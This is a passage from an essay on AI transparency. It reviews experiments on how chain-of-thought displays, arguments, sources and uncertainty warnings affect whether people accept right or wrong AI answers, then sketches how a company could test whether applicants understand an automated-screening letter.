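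The gaps also exclude people who answered "don't know". For public documentation, 97 people gave that answer, almost a quarter of the sample, and they may be the people documentation helps least.

The survey's main limitation is that it measured awareness and satisfaction rather than understanding. Someone could rate a system card highly without being able to say where the model fails. Researchers could test the card by giving it to people who must choose a model for a particular job and checking whether they choose better than people without it.

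### Explanations, sources and expressed doubt

Palod and colleagues tested explanations by measuring how often people accepted right and wrong answers. They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry, with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They earned a bonus each time they judged correctly whether the AI was right. Each of five groups of 25 saw something different with the answer.

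| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | Not applicable |
| The model's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

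In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a chain of thought judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments on both sides. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support a weaker conclusion.

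People who heard both sides accepted wrong answers about 7 percentage points less often than people who saw no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference has a standard error of about 7 points and could easily be chance. The approach is worth testing in a larger trial.

The helpfulness ratings are more troubling. When asked how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, participants rated the one-sided argument highest, although a different model had written it after the answer had been given. They gave the lowest rating to the chain of thought, which the AI had produced on the way to its answer.

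People judged answers less accurately when they found the chain of thought helpful. They accepted 86.7 per cent of those answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. They gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called an explanation helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. Even so, a developer who chose explanations by user ratings would pick the one-sided argument, the version with which people accepted wrong answers most often.

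Sources may be more useful than explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. People with sources spent longer on the task, especially when the answer was wrong, which suggests they were checking. Even an unfaithful citation can help by prompting people to check. But the sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate and relevant, and broken links or irrelevant pages would probably not help.

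Showing people a model's uncertainty has had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites one laboratory study in which signs of uncertainty reduced reliance on wrong answers, and another in which highlighting the model's confidence helped people catch errors. It also describes other experiments in which marking individual words as uncertain reduced reliance on wrong answers, but often slowed people down and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance.

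Warnings about uncertainty can fail by making people doubt all advice, including advice that is right. In the earlier example, suppose a warning lowered the share of right advice that people followed from 95 to 85 per cent, and the share of wrong advice they followed from 70 to 55 per cent. They would catch nine errors instead of six, but their score would fall from 82 to 77.

Confidence figures also have to be accurate. One option in the survey by Smith and colleagues was the message "I am 96% confident that this answer is correct", which is useful only if about 96 in 100 such answers are right. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that language models are often overconfident, particularly on specialised subjects. Even with an accurate figure, users can't tell which answers are wrong without checking them, though they can use the figure to decide whether checking is worth the effort.

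### What a duty to be understood would require

A company could meet a duty to inform by sending the applicant a letter. A duty to be understood would also make the company responsible for what its intended readers could reasonably take from the letter, which it could learn only by testing the letter on people like them.

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) rates AI systems on five scales. One of them, "transparency", measures how well users can understand and predict a system. At the second of its four levels, users have a rough idea of how the system produces its results. At the third, their idea is approximate but faithful, and at the fourth it is accurate. The researchers say that a full rating at the top level requires tests with end-users, because the scale concerns users' understanding.

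The top level would be too demanding as a general legal duty. It also requires the developer to know why the system produced its outputs, which developers of large language models cannot yet reliably establish. A narrower duty could cover what a company does know, such as what the software did, what data it used and how people can ask for a review.

The recruiting company could test its letter on 60 people who resemble its applicants, including weak readers and people who are still learning the language. They could keep the letter in front of them, as real applicants would, and answer four questions:

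- Did a person read the CV?
- What did the software record about a forklift licence?
- What change would have led to an interview?
- What can the applicant do if the record is wrong?

If 48 of the 60 answered correctly, the share among similar readers would probably be between 70 and 90 per cent. That range is narrow enough to identify a bad letter, but not to choose between two good ones. The company should check the answers against its own records rather than the letter, because otherwise a clear but false letter would pass.

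Recruiters need a different test, because they use the tool to make decisions. The company could give them 50 scored CVs, including ten on which the tool had missed a licence, and record how often they followed the correct scores and how often they followed the wrong ones, with and without an explanation. A test of a label should check whether viewers take "AI-generated" to mean "false", and what they conclude about posts without a label.

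Some readers will misunderstand any text, so the duty should set a target for how well the intended audience as a whole understands it. Testing costs money, but small firms could reuse wording that a regulator has already tested. A company should not be responsible for everything people do with information they have understood, since some people who knew the confession was fake still relied on it. But if most readers of the letter cannot say how to correct a mistake in their record, the company should rewrite the letter and test it again. If several drafts fail, applicants may need to talk to someone who can answer their questions.
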